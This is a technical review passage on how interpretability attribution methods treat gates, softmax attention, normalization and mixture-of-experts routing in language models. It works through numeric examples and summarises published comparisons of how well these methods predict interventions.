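With both signals reversed, the model favored "Bob" almost as strongly as it had favored "Alice", and the name movers attended to the first "Bob" and copied it. The position signal had the larger effect. It acts as a pointer because it gives the name movers the location of a name but not the name itself.

The nearest equivalent in a program may be reading a list at a computed index, as in out := names[i], rather than an if-statement. The program copies an entry into out, and i only determines which one, like the position counter in Hough and Bell's web-address decoder. A tracker that ignored the index would trace "Alice" back to the first mention of Alice and find no influence from the second "Bob".

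A test that changes only the input supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the correct name again, such as "Alice had a good day". The model then scored the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of the wrong name instead lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. An extra "Alice" makes the right answer less likely because it makes Alice look like the repeated name.

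The choice is graded, however. On average, the name movers give "Alice" a weight of 0.59. At that weight the factor s(1 − s) is 0.24, close to its maximum, so the weight still responds to small changes in the scores. The partly altered signals in the table also gave intermediate results, although averages over many sentences could hide sharper switches in individual ones. The circuit is also only a partial account, since it reproduces 87% of the logit difference and does not explain the MLP layers. If researchers disable the name movers, other heads compensate for most of the loss.

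### When only some experts run

A mixture-of-experts layer makes a hard choice. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form:

g(x) = softmax(W_r x)

y = Σ_{i in T} g_i(x) · E_i(x)

Here W_r is the router's weight matrix, E_i is expert i, and T contains the k experts with the largest weights. Only these experts run, so each expert's computation is control dependent on the router in the ordinary sense. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes the router's output as "a control signal", since the router selects experts without transforming the input.

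Choosing one expert can make a layer's output jump, whereas a ReLU's output changes continuously. Suppose a layer has two experts whose outputs are 3 and 17, and it runs only the one with the larger weight. If the weights change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the layer's output goes from 0.51 × 3 = 1.53 to 0.51 × 17 = 8.67. An attention head with the same weights and values would only go from 9.86 to 10.14, because it adds both weighted values.

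The jump cannot be predicted from the gradient at the starting point, which even has the wrong sign. Raising the second expert's score by 0.08 swaps the two weights. Before the swap, this score affects the output only through the softmax denominator, where a higher score reduces the first expert's weight. Extrapolating from the slope therefore gives a fall of 0.06, but the output rises by 7.14. The slope does not depend on the second expert's output of 17, because that expert has not run.

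The router still gets a gradient because each selected expert's output is multiplied by its weight. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) notes that without this factor, a router that selects a single expert could not learn by gradient. Some models rescale the selected weights to add up to 1. If such a model selects only one expert, that expert's weight is always 1, so the gradient disappears again.

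*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of training the router. The usual way passes gradients only through the selected experts. The other keeps the hard selection in the forward pass but treats it as smooth when computing gradients, as Quera-Bofarull and colleagues describe for hard thresholds, so every expert's weight receives a gradient. However, the slope of the output with respect to an expert's weight is that expert's output, so computing the exact gradient requires running the experts the router did not select.

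Ordinary training evaluates only the selected route, so the router gets no direct evidence about the alternatives. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined such alternatives in four models. In two of the models, retraining only the final layer's router changed the results on competition mathematics problems. The researchers take this as evidence that some failures come from poor routing and not only from limited experts.

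### Attribution through a router

Attribution within a single run gives an unselected expert a score of zero. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared prompts written to match an expert's apparent specialty with prompts written for other experts in the same layer. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on the other prompts, and the expert's attribution was close to zero. That score correctly describes what the expert added to the output. But the output also depended on the router not choosing the expert, just as the value of y in the three-line program can depend on line 3 not running.

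Lasy and colleagues try to explain why the router selects particular experts. They use sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and estimate how removing each feature would affect the router's selection. In gpt-oss-20b, these features predicted the selected experts with an F1 score of 0.73.

The 20 most predictive features for an expert fell into about 11 groups by meaning on average, compared with about 17 for a random selection. An expert's test would therefore be a long list of loosely related cases joined by "or" if written as a branch condition, which makes a router harder to read than a test such as "if the username exists".

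Changing an expert can also affect later routers, because it changes the residual stream they take as input. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) predicts the effect of replacing one expert with another, and its predictions became more accurate when it added a correction for the experts that later layers reselect. An estimate from derivatives already worked well when the later selections were held fixed. When those selections could change, computing derivatives at more points did little to reduce the error. This suggests that the error came mostly from jumps, which derivatives do not capture even when computed at many points.

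The same paper reports a related finding by Nguyen about integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path between two inputs so that the scores add up to the total change in output. If the routers choose again at each point on the path, the scores can miss part of that change. Fixing the routing reduces this gap, but the scores then describe a model that cannot switch experts.

To separate changes in a gate from changes in its signal across two inputs, researchers need the same gate and signal in both runs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that two inputs may go to different experts, each with its own gates and signals, so this comparison has no meaning for the layer as a whole. Researchers can still patch the layer's total output, which enters the residual stream as usual.

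### Sampling a token

A language model's final softmax turns scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system then draws one token, or takes the most likely one, and uses it as the input to the next step. A position with an attention weight of 0.4 contributes 40% of its value vector to a head's output, but a token with a probability of 0.4 contributes either its whole embedding or nothing to the next step.

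With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chosen token can carry at most log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits, of information about the computation that produced it. Information can also reach later text through attention, because later positions can attend to the vectors that the model computed at earlier positions.

A small change in the final scores usually leaves the choice of token unchanged, but occasionally it produces a different token and a different continuation. The choice itself therefore has a slope of zero almost everywhere, like the output of the three-line program. This matters in Gollapudi and colleagues' model because, if the model gets the first digit of a document's code wrong, no choice of the remaining digits can identify the right document.

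Part of their training deals with such mistakes. The model first generates a four-digit code with gradients turned off. It then processes the same code as a fixed input with gradients on. These gradients show how to improve each digit's probabilities given the digits before it, but not how a different early digit would have changed the later ones. Even so, with 5,000 documents, the model found the right one 18.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for a version trained without this step.

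One can also calculate a gradient for the average over many draws. Let p_t be the probability of token t, and let Y_t be the average of some later result after that token, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall average is Ȳ = Σ_t p_t Y_t, which has the same form as the output of an attention head. If a_t is the token's final score, the derivative is

∂Ȳ/∂a_t = p_t(Y_t − Ȳ)

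An attention head computes all its values in a single run, but a run of the sampler shows what happens after only one of the possible tokens. Estimating this derivative therefore takes many runs, and the derivative for a rare token will be close to zero even if choosing that token would change the answer completely.

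## What do attribution methods lose when they freeze or linearize gates?

Every attribution method needs rules for passing credit back through activation functions, gated products, softmax and normalization. It can use the true slope at each step, even where that slope is close to zero, as it is in the softmax of an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position. It can also replace the step with a simpler one, usually by holding a gate constant, which loses different information than using the true slope does.

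### The rules

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the slope of the output f with respect to it:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Attribution patching uses the same slopes but multiplies them by the difference between two runs, xᵢ′ − xᵢ. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that slopes describe how small changes would affect an output but do not account for its actual value. Integrated gradients multiplies an input's difference from a baseline by the average slope along the path between the two.

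Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output's value and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. It aims for conservation, which means that the scores in each layer add up to the output. In a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to what it contributed to the sum. Nonlinear steps need rules of their own, and several versions of LRP differ in which rules they use:

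- CP-LRP comes from Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*. It holds the attention weights and the normalization scale constant and uses ordinary slopes elsewhere.
- Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass credit through the softmax as well, and divide the credit for a product equally between its factors.
- Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep attribution patching's difference between two runs but replace the slope with a coefficient from LRP.

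Attribution graphs, introduced by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, show how learned features affect one another on a single prompt.

| Method | Activation function z·g(z) | Product in a gated MLP | Softmax attention | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, attribution patching | True slope | True slope for both factors | True slope | True slope |
| Integrated gradients | Average of true slopes | Average of true slopes | Average of true slopes | Average of true slopes |
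| CP-LRP | True slope | True slope for both factors | Weights constant | Scale constant |
| AttnLRP | g(z) constant | Half the credit to each factor | Half to the values, half to the weights and back through the softmax slope | Scale constant |
| RelP | g(z) constant | Half the credit to each factor | Weights constant | Scale constant |
| Attribution graphs | Learned features replace the MLP | Learned features replace the MLP | Weights constant | Scale constant |

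Some later implementations of CP-LRP also hold g(z) constant, which takes one instruction in most automatic differentiation software. This changes only the backward pass, so the network's output stays the same.

The attributions for a gated neuron depend heavily on how a method handles products. With a gate input of 3 and a linear input of 2, the neuron's output is SiLU(3) · 2 = 5.72. Gradient × input gives 6.53 to the gate input and 5.72 to the linear input, which sum to more than twice the output. Holding the whole factor SiLU(3) constant gives 5.72 to the linear input and nothing to the gate input. AttnLRP and RelP split the output equally, giving each input 2.86.

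Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. When both factors start at zero, the first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes the whole product, so each averages half. The two shares add up to the effect of removing both inputs, but removing only one also lowers the output by 5.72, which is twice its share.

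The credit assigned by equal splitting also depends on how the formula is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In either case, setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24. Similarly, automatic differentiation can compute different derivatives for two programs that use branches to express the same function. In the product example, however, the true derivatives agree, and the rule for dividing credit causes the difference.

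### Why hold a gate constant?

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights, which they call "gating terms", constant because gradient × input breaks conservation in an attention head, meaning that the attributions don't sum to the head's output. The excess comes from the gate term and depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the values. Its size can be calculated from the close contest in the previous section, where the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the values are 1, 5 and 10, and the head's output is 2.79.

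| Method | Credit to the values | Credit to the query | Credit to the keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.79 | −1.84 | −1.84 | −0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 2.79 | 0 | 0 | 2.79 |
| AttnLRP | 1.39 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.47 |

The query's credit is negative under gradient × input because a larger query would widen the gaps between the scores and give more weight to position 1, which has the lowest value. The keys get the same credit for the same reason. These credits correctly describe the effect of small changes, but the total credit of −0.89 does little to explain an output of 2.79.

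CP-LRP's scores add up to the output, but they give the query no credit, however much it influenced where the head attended. AttnLRP gives the query some credit but accounts for only 0.47 of the output. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias in the softmax, reasoning that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

Normalization breaks conservation more severely. Doubling every entry of a vector nearly halves the scale, so the normalized vector barely changes. The change in the signal and the gate term therefore cancel almost completely. Gradient × input preserves only a fraction ε/(ε + Var) of the total credit, where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. Holding the scale constant removes the gate term and restores the total.

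### What a frozen attribution graph shows

Attribution graphs, which the AI company Anthropic developed, apply this approach to a whole language model. Ameisen and colleagues tried them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

The first step is to train a transcoder, a sparse replacement for an MLP layer. The transcoder's units, called features, are meant to be interpretable. In the cross-layer version used here, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold, and training penalizes activity so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

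A transcoder only approximates a model's MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their best transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study, which adds the reconstruction errors back as constants and copies the attention weights and normalization scales from the original run. This version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt.

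The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, so the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activity of s, and w_st adds up all the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the OV paths of the attention heads. The edges that arrive at t, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its input before the threshold. A pruning step then removes most of the graph and keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output.

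Because the graph holds attention weights constant, no edge shows how a feature changed them. Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts where this leaves out the most interesting part. The first is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from features on the earlier word "Sally" to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not that the model attended to the name because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

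The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and also from a direct path from the letter "B". Neither path explains how the model knew that 1945 was correct. If 1945 and 1865 were swapped, the right answer would be C even though the letters had not moved, so the letter B alone cannot explain the choice.

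In both cases the graph omits what selected the source, much as a data-only tracker would omit the index i in out := names[i]. Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand, without guidance from the graph, and found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features affected the answer.

They chose their main case studies so that attention would not be central, and report that for many other prompts, omitting attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) repeat this assessment in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and describe an extension that attributes the attention scores.

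The omission can also make an input look unimportant. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. If so, the low score is a result of the method, and changing the word could still change the output.

Testing a graph by intervention may not expose the problem. Ameisen and colleagues change the activity of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They hold the attention weights at their original values during these tests, so a successful test supports the graph's account of what moves along the existing attention pattern but can't show whether the intervention would have changed that pattern.

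Holding the normalization scale constant also removes a limit on the size of effects. In the original model, a component that writes a large vector to the residual stream increases the stream's variance, so normalization scales everything down. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected transcoder version, where the scale is constant. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers, and the effects diverged much more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the missing normalization is responsible.

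### When the gate term is nearly zero

Methods that use true slopes keep the gate term, but it may be too small to notice. In the previous section's example of a head with a clear winner, the slope predicted almost none of the change when the third score rose from 0 to 15, so attribution patching would give this score almost no credit.

AttnLRP does not solve this, because its softmax rule uses the same slope:

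credit to score i = aᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · ΣR)

Here aᵢ is the score, sᵢ is the attention weight, Rᵢ is the credit that reached this weight, and ΣR is the total over all the weights. In the clear-winner example, the attention weights receive half of the credit for the output of 1.0. The rule passes about −0.004 to the scores and leaves the rest to the hidden bias. The query and keys then share this −0.004, although they caused the head to copy a value of 1 rather than 10.

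You et al. suspect that a similar error can occur when the weights are spread out. If several scores are large but nearly equal, the weights look flat and the slope gives little indication of which inputs matter. Removing an input could still lower its score by far more than the small changes the slope describes. They also point out that equal weights may only be the head's default behaviour. In that case, passing credit through the weights spreads it across inputs that have almost no effect when removed.

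Integrated gradients remedies saturation because it also samples points where the gate is changing. For example, we can measure the slope at ten equally spaced points as the third score rises from 0 to 15. The slope is large near 10, where this score overtakes the first. Multiplying the average slope by 15 gives an estimated rise of about 9.0, close to the true 8.9.

The same calculation works for an internal value. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) move a neuron's activity in ten steps from its value on one input to its value on another, and let the rest of the model respond at each step. Each step needs its own backward pass.

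This depends on having a suitable baseline. Arora and colleagues use zero when there is no second input to compare with. Zero is a natural "off" value for a neuron's activity, but it may not be for a gate's input. In the earlier sigmoid conditional, 3 · σ(s), the gate is on at s = 4.6 and off at s = −4.6. A path from −4.6 to 4.6 gives the full effect of 2.94, while a path from zero to 4.6 gives only 1.47 because the gate starts half open.

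Averaging also doesn't help with a true jump. The slope of the three-line program is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Integrated gradients therefore gives x a score of zero on a path from −7 to 7, whether it averages over ten points or ten thousand. The method works only if the gate opens gradually enough for some of the points to fall where it is opening.

### When the alternative did not fire

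An attribution graph contains only the features that were active on its prompt. If a feature stayed off, its activity a_s is zero, and so are all its outgoing edges. Its incoming edges could explain why it stayed off, but the graph omits them along with the feature. The same problem arises in the three-line program when x = −7 and line 3 does not run.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has features that represent being unable to answer a question. Features for entities the model knows, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan but not the invented "Michael Batkin", suppress these "can't answer" features. To explain why the model gave an answer about someone, including a hallucinated one, a researcher has to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. A graph for the answered prompt leaves them out by default, so it doesn't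 show that the model might have refused.

The researchers found the relevant features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. As with noninterference, the second run provided information that the first could not. A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can also add it to the graph by hand, but no one can inspect all 30 million features.

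Ameisen and colleagues suggest another search, which would remove active features one at a time and look for inactive features that switch on. Like the debugging method that reruns a program with one branch forced the other way, this search would need many runs. It would also miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because the feature would stay off when only one of them is removed.

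Looking at the transcoder's weights instead of a single prompt might seem to avoid the problem, because the weights include connections to inactive features. However, most pairs of features have some connection, and many of these connections never matter in practice. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight between features i and j by

E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over many texts. This gives little weight to features that are rarely active together. If i suppresses j so reliably that they are never active together, the result is exactly zero, so the filter removes the strongest inhibitory connections along with the irrelevant ones.

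### Is the conditional structure exactly what is lost?

ReLU passes on the same value it tests, z, so an attribution method that follows the signal also follows the quantity being tested. This is why treating the mask as a constant leaves the gradient unchanged away from zero. The branch in the three-line program instead tests x and assigns a constant, so a data-only taint tracker misses the dependence on x. ReLU is therefore the first difficulty for the claim that attribution, like such a tracker, keeps data flow and loses control flow.

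The gradient depends on the outcome of every such test. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass through a ReLU network as a game that starts at the output. At each neuron, a player stops if the neuron is off and otherwise continues to the neurons that feed it. The paper proves that the sum of the resulting paths, with their weights and signs, is exactly the gradient. In the small network from an earlier section, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), the player continues through both neurons at x = 2, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. At x = 0.5 the player stops at the second neuron, so the slope is 1. The frozen masks therefore preserve which path the network took, but not what another path would have given.

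The same paper treats attention weights as fixed, and notes that the result explains the network given the attention pattern that occurred. In attention, unlike in ReLU, the quantity that sets the gate is separate from the signal. The query at the reading position affects a head's output only through the weights, so freezing them removes all of the query's influence through that head. A gated MLP has the same separation, and holding its whole gate constant would give the gate input no credit. The equal split avoids this by dividing the credit, but it introduces the errors described above.

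Attribution graphs also preserve some conditions quite well, because their edges explain a feature's input before the threshold. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku includes features that respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They promote results that end in 5. In a program, this would be a conditional:

```
if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 then
    result ends in 5
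```

In the graph, features for the two final digits feed the combined feature, which shows where both parts of the condition come from. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit of either number, the combined features and the later features for a result ending in 5 also weakened, but the features for the sum's approximate size were mostly unaffected. With the features for the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph and these experiments explain the test on the digits, but not the attention heads that brought the two digits together.

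One can read the known-entity circuit in the same way after adding the missing features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature switches on when its input is above 1. The question contributes +4 and the features for a known person contribute −6, so the input is −2 and the feature stays off. Without the −6, the input would be 4 and the feature would switch on. Linear edges are enough to work this out, because the input is a linear sum and one can apply the threshold afterwards. The original graph lacked the "can't answer" feature, and adding it shows the condition without any new way of handling gates. The calculation still assumes that the attention weights would stay the same for an unknown person, which need not be true.

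The claim also fails in the other direction, since some of what these methods lose is not conditional. The normalization scale varies smoothly and does not select between alternatives, yet freezing it can badly distort the size of an effect. Equal splitting gives inconsistent answers for a product of three numbers. Attribution graphs also lose whatever their transcoders fail to reconstruct. In one example from the study, the model refused a deliberately misspelled request for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, which has no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

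## Why do methods that freeze gates often predict interventions better?

In several experiments, methods that freeze gates predicted interventions more accurately than methods that use true slopes. This is unexpected because freezing a gate leaves out the gate term.

### Results for words, components and neurons

You et al. compared CP-LRP, which holds attention weights constant, with AttnLRP, which passes some of the credit back through the softmax. They tested both methods on BERT, a 12-layer transformer, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and much longer reviews from IMDB. They compared each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the model's output falls when one token is masked. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP.

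They also removed tokens cumulatively. With a good ranking, the output falls quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The gap in the table is the difference between the average outputs for the two orders, so a larger gap means a better ranking.

| Ranking | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
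| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP has a much higher correlation than AttnLRP but a slightly smaller gap. It is worse at identifying the most relevant tokens but better at identifying the least relevant ones. On IMDB, it has a larger gap and almost the same correlation. The big improvement in correlation therefore appears on only one of the two datasets, and the cumulative tests don't consistently favour either method.

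The choice of layers also matters. Holding attention weights constant in only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55 on SST, slightly higher than holding them constant in all twelve. Holding them constant in only the first six gave 0.29.

The evidence for internal components comes from more models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well attribution patching and RelP predict the effects of activation patching on the indirect-object task. They used 100 pairs of sentences, with the two names swapped within each pair, and patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

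| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
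| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvement is usually largest for MLP outputs and small for attention outputs, where attribution patching already did well in most models. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's predictions are still rather poor.

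However, these results are not evidence for freezing attention. RelP's rules include one that holds attention weights constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in these experiments. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they held only the normalization scale and the activation function's multiplier constant. In Qwen2 and Gemma, they also split the credit equally in the gated MLPs.

Arora and colleagues held attention weights constant when they applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the MLP neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones intact, and replaced the activity of all the others with its average over a dataset. With about 200 neurons kept intact, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. When they instead replaced the activity of those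 200 and kept the rest, the preference almost disappeared.

Integrated gradients needed more neurons to achieve this, even though it used ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues ran these tests on the original model, whose gates could respond to the changes, so RelP's advantage didn't come from testing a simplified copy. But RelP did no better than integrated gradients when they used features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the residual stream instead of neurons.

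### Interventions are usually large changes

Patching or removing a component usually changes it a lot, and for a large change a frozen gate can give a better estimate than the true slope. For example, GELU's frozen multiplier gives a better estimate when its input is set to zero.

Normalization has a similar property. In a simplified version that divides a vector by its length, suppose activation patching replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so the normalized vector goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), a change of (0.4, −0.8). Holding the scale at 5 predicts exactly this, because (2, −4)/5 = (0.4, −0.8). The true slope predicts (0.64, −0.48) because it leaves out the part of the change that lies along the original vector. Making a vector slightly longer or shorter doesn't affect its normalized version, but that part of the change matters in a large swap like this one.

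If a component is removed instead of swapped, the length usually changes too, and the frozen scale can be quite inaccurate. Suppose components A and B write 3 and 1 in the same direction, and the rest of the vector has length 1 in a perpendicular direction. The normalized signal is 4/√(4² + 1²) = 0.97. The table shows how much it falls when A, B or both are removed.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
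|---|---|---|---|
| True fall | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from the slope | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Predicted with the scale frozen | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Removing A has a surprisingly small effect because the vector becomes shorter, so normalization amplifies B's contribution from 0.24 to 0.71. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The slope underestimates the effect of removing A and the frozen scale overestimates it, though the slope is closer. But the frozen scale predicts the effect of removing both exactly, because there is no signal left to amplify. This gives frozen methods an advantage in tests that remove many components together.

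A slope can also overestimate an effect by counting it twice, as in the earlier conditional c·a when both factors dropped to zero. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which one input, X = 3, feeds both a query and a key. With weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting X to zero therefore removes 180. The gradient adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, and multiplying by the change in X gives

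3 · (4 · 15 + 12 · 5) = 360

The equal split halves the gradient, which gives the right answer here but not for every change. If X falls only to 1, the product falls by 160, while the gradient predicts 240 and half the gradient predicts 120. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may affect mainly the query or mainly the key. If it affects only one of them, the ordinary gradient is correct without halving.

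Equal splitting may help explain why AttnLRP matched leave-one-out poorly on SST. Because the values get only half of the credit at each attention layer, a token whose influence passes through the value paths of three layers keeps only one-eighth of its credit along that route. CP-LRP doesn't halve the credit. You et al. changed the softmax rule and the split together, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. But softmax can't explain AttnLRP's poor match in a small attention network that had no softmax, where the correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the order of multiplication.

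### Removing normalization did not help

If normalization were the main source of error in attribution patching, attribution patching should be more accurate in a model without normalization. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the varying scale in each normalization layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little more after each replacement. On a filtered set of texts, the final models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalization.

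They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, patching the residual stream before each layer on 480 indirect-object prompts. As a control, they gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training but kept its normalization. Removing normalization made essentially no difference to the accuracy of attribution patching, which changed by an average of −0.026 across layers (positive would mean improvement), with a standard deviation of 0.082.

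This does not necessarily contradict RelP's success in raising the correlation for the same model's residual stream from 0.75 to 0.97. RelP held both the multiplier in GELU and the normalization scale constant, and the RelP paper reports only the combined result, so much of the improvement may have come from GELU. The two studies also used different measures of accuracy, and a model trained to work without normalization may rely more on its other nonlinear steps. Baroni and colleagues conclude that attribution patching's errors probably come from those other steps.

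In a second experiment by Baroni and colleagues, freezing the scale predicted an intervention badly. They removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream and measured the effect on the score for the correct next token. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates that held the final normalization scale constant were off by 49% of the average true effect. In the model without normalization, the error was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear.

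Estimates with errors this large can still correlate highly with the true effects. If every estimate is exactly three times the true effect, the correlation is 1. In the example with components A and B, freezing the scale overestimates both individual effects but still ranks A above B.

### When attention heads have a backup

Edin and colleagues describe another form of self-repair, in the softmax. Suppose a head's attention weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values are [1, 1, 0], so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

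They compare this with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and stopping only one of them would not have saved him. A test that stops one soldier at a time would therefore show no effect from either shot.

The slope has the same problem. Raising the first score moves attention weight to the first position from another with the same value, so the output doesn't change. The slope is therefore 0 with respect to the first score, although it is 1 with respect to the first attention *weight*, and the query and keys get no credit for directing the head to these two positions instead of the third.

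Real softmax weights never reach zero, so the cancellation is only approximate. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values, the output is 0.991. Lowering either 4 alone to 0 reduces the output by 0.009. Lowering both reduces it by 0.324, about 19 times the sum of the separate effects.

To find out how common this is, Edin and colleagues looked for influential heads in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and contributed almost equally to the output. They found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two highest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose only to get a manageable set of examples.

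To fix this, they change the softmax in the backward pass only. They divide all the scores by a temperature of 2, recalculate the attention weights and use the new weights to compute the slope. These weights are more even, so positions with different values have more influence and the gains and losses cancel less completely. For scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063, and the slope for the first score rises from 0.0045 to 0.030.

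The full method, called GIM (gradient interaction modifications), combines this with holding the normalization scale constant and splitting credit for a product equally among its factors. Unlike CP-LRP, it keeps a path through the attention scores, so queries and keys can still get credit. GIM therefore freezes one kind of gate and changes the slope of another.

The higher temperature is a fairly crude correction. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 because it worked well with one model on two datasets, and much higher values made the attributions worse. The correction also assumes that an intervention changes all the competing scores together. If it changes only one, the ordinary slope is correctly small and GIM will overestimate the effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the better estimate depends on the intervention being predicted.

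### GIM's results on two circuit scores

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The task is to find a circuit, a set of connections that accounts for the model's behaviour. The benchmark keeps a given share of the highest-scoring connections and gives all the others the values they have on a different input. It then calculates

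f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

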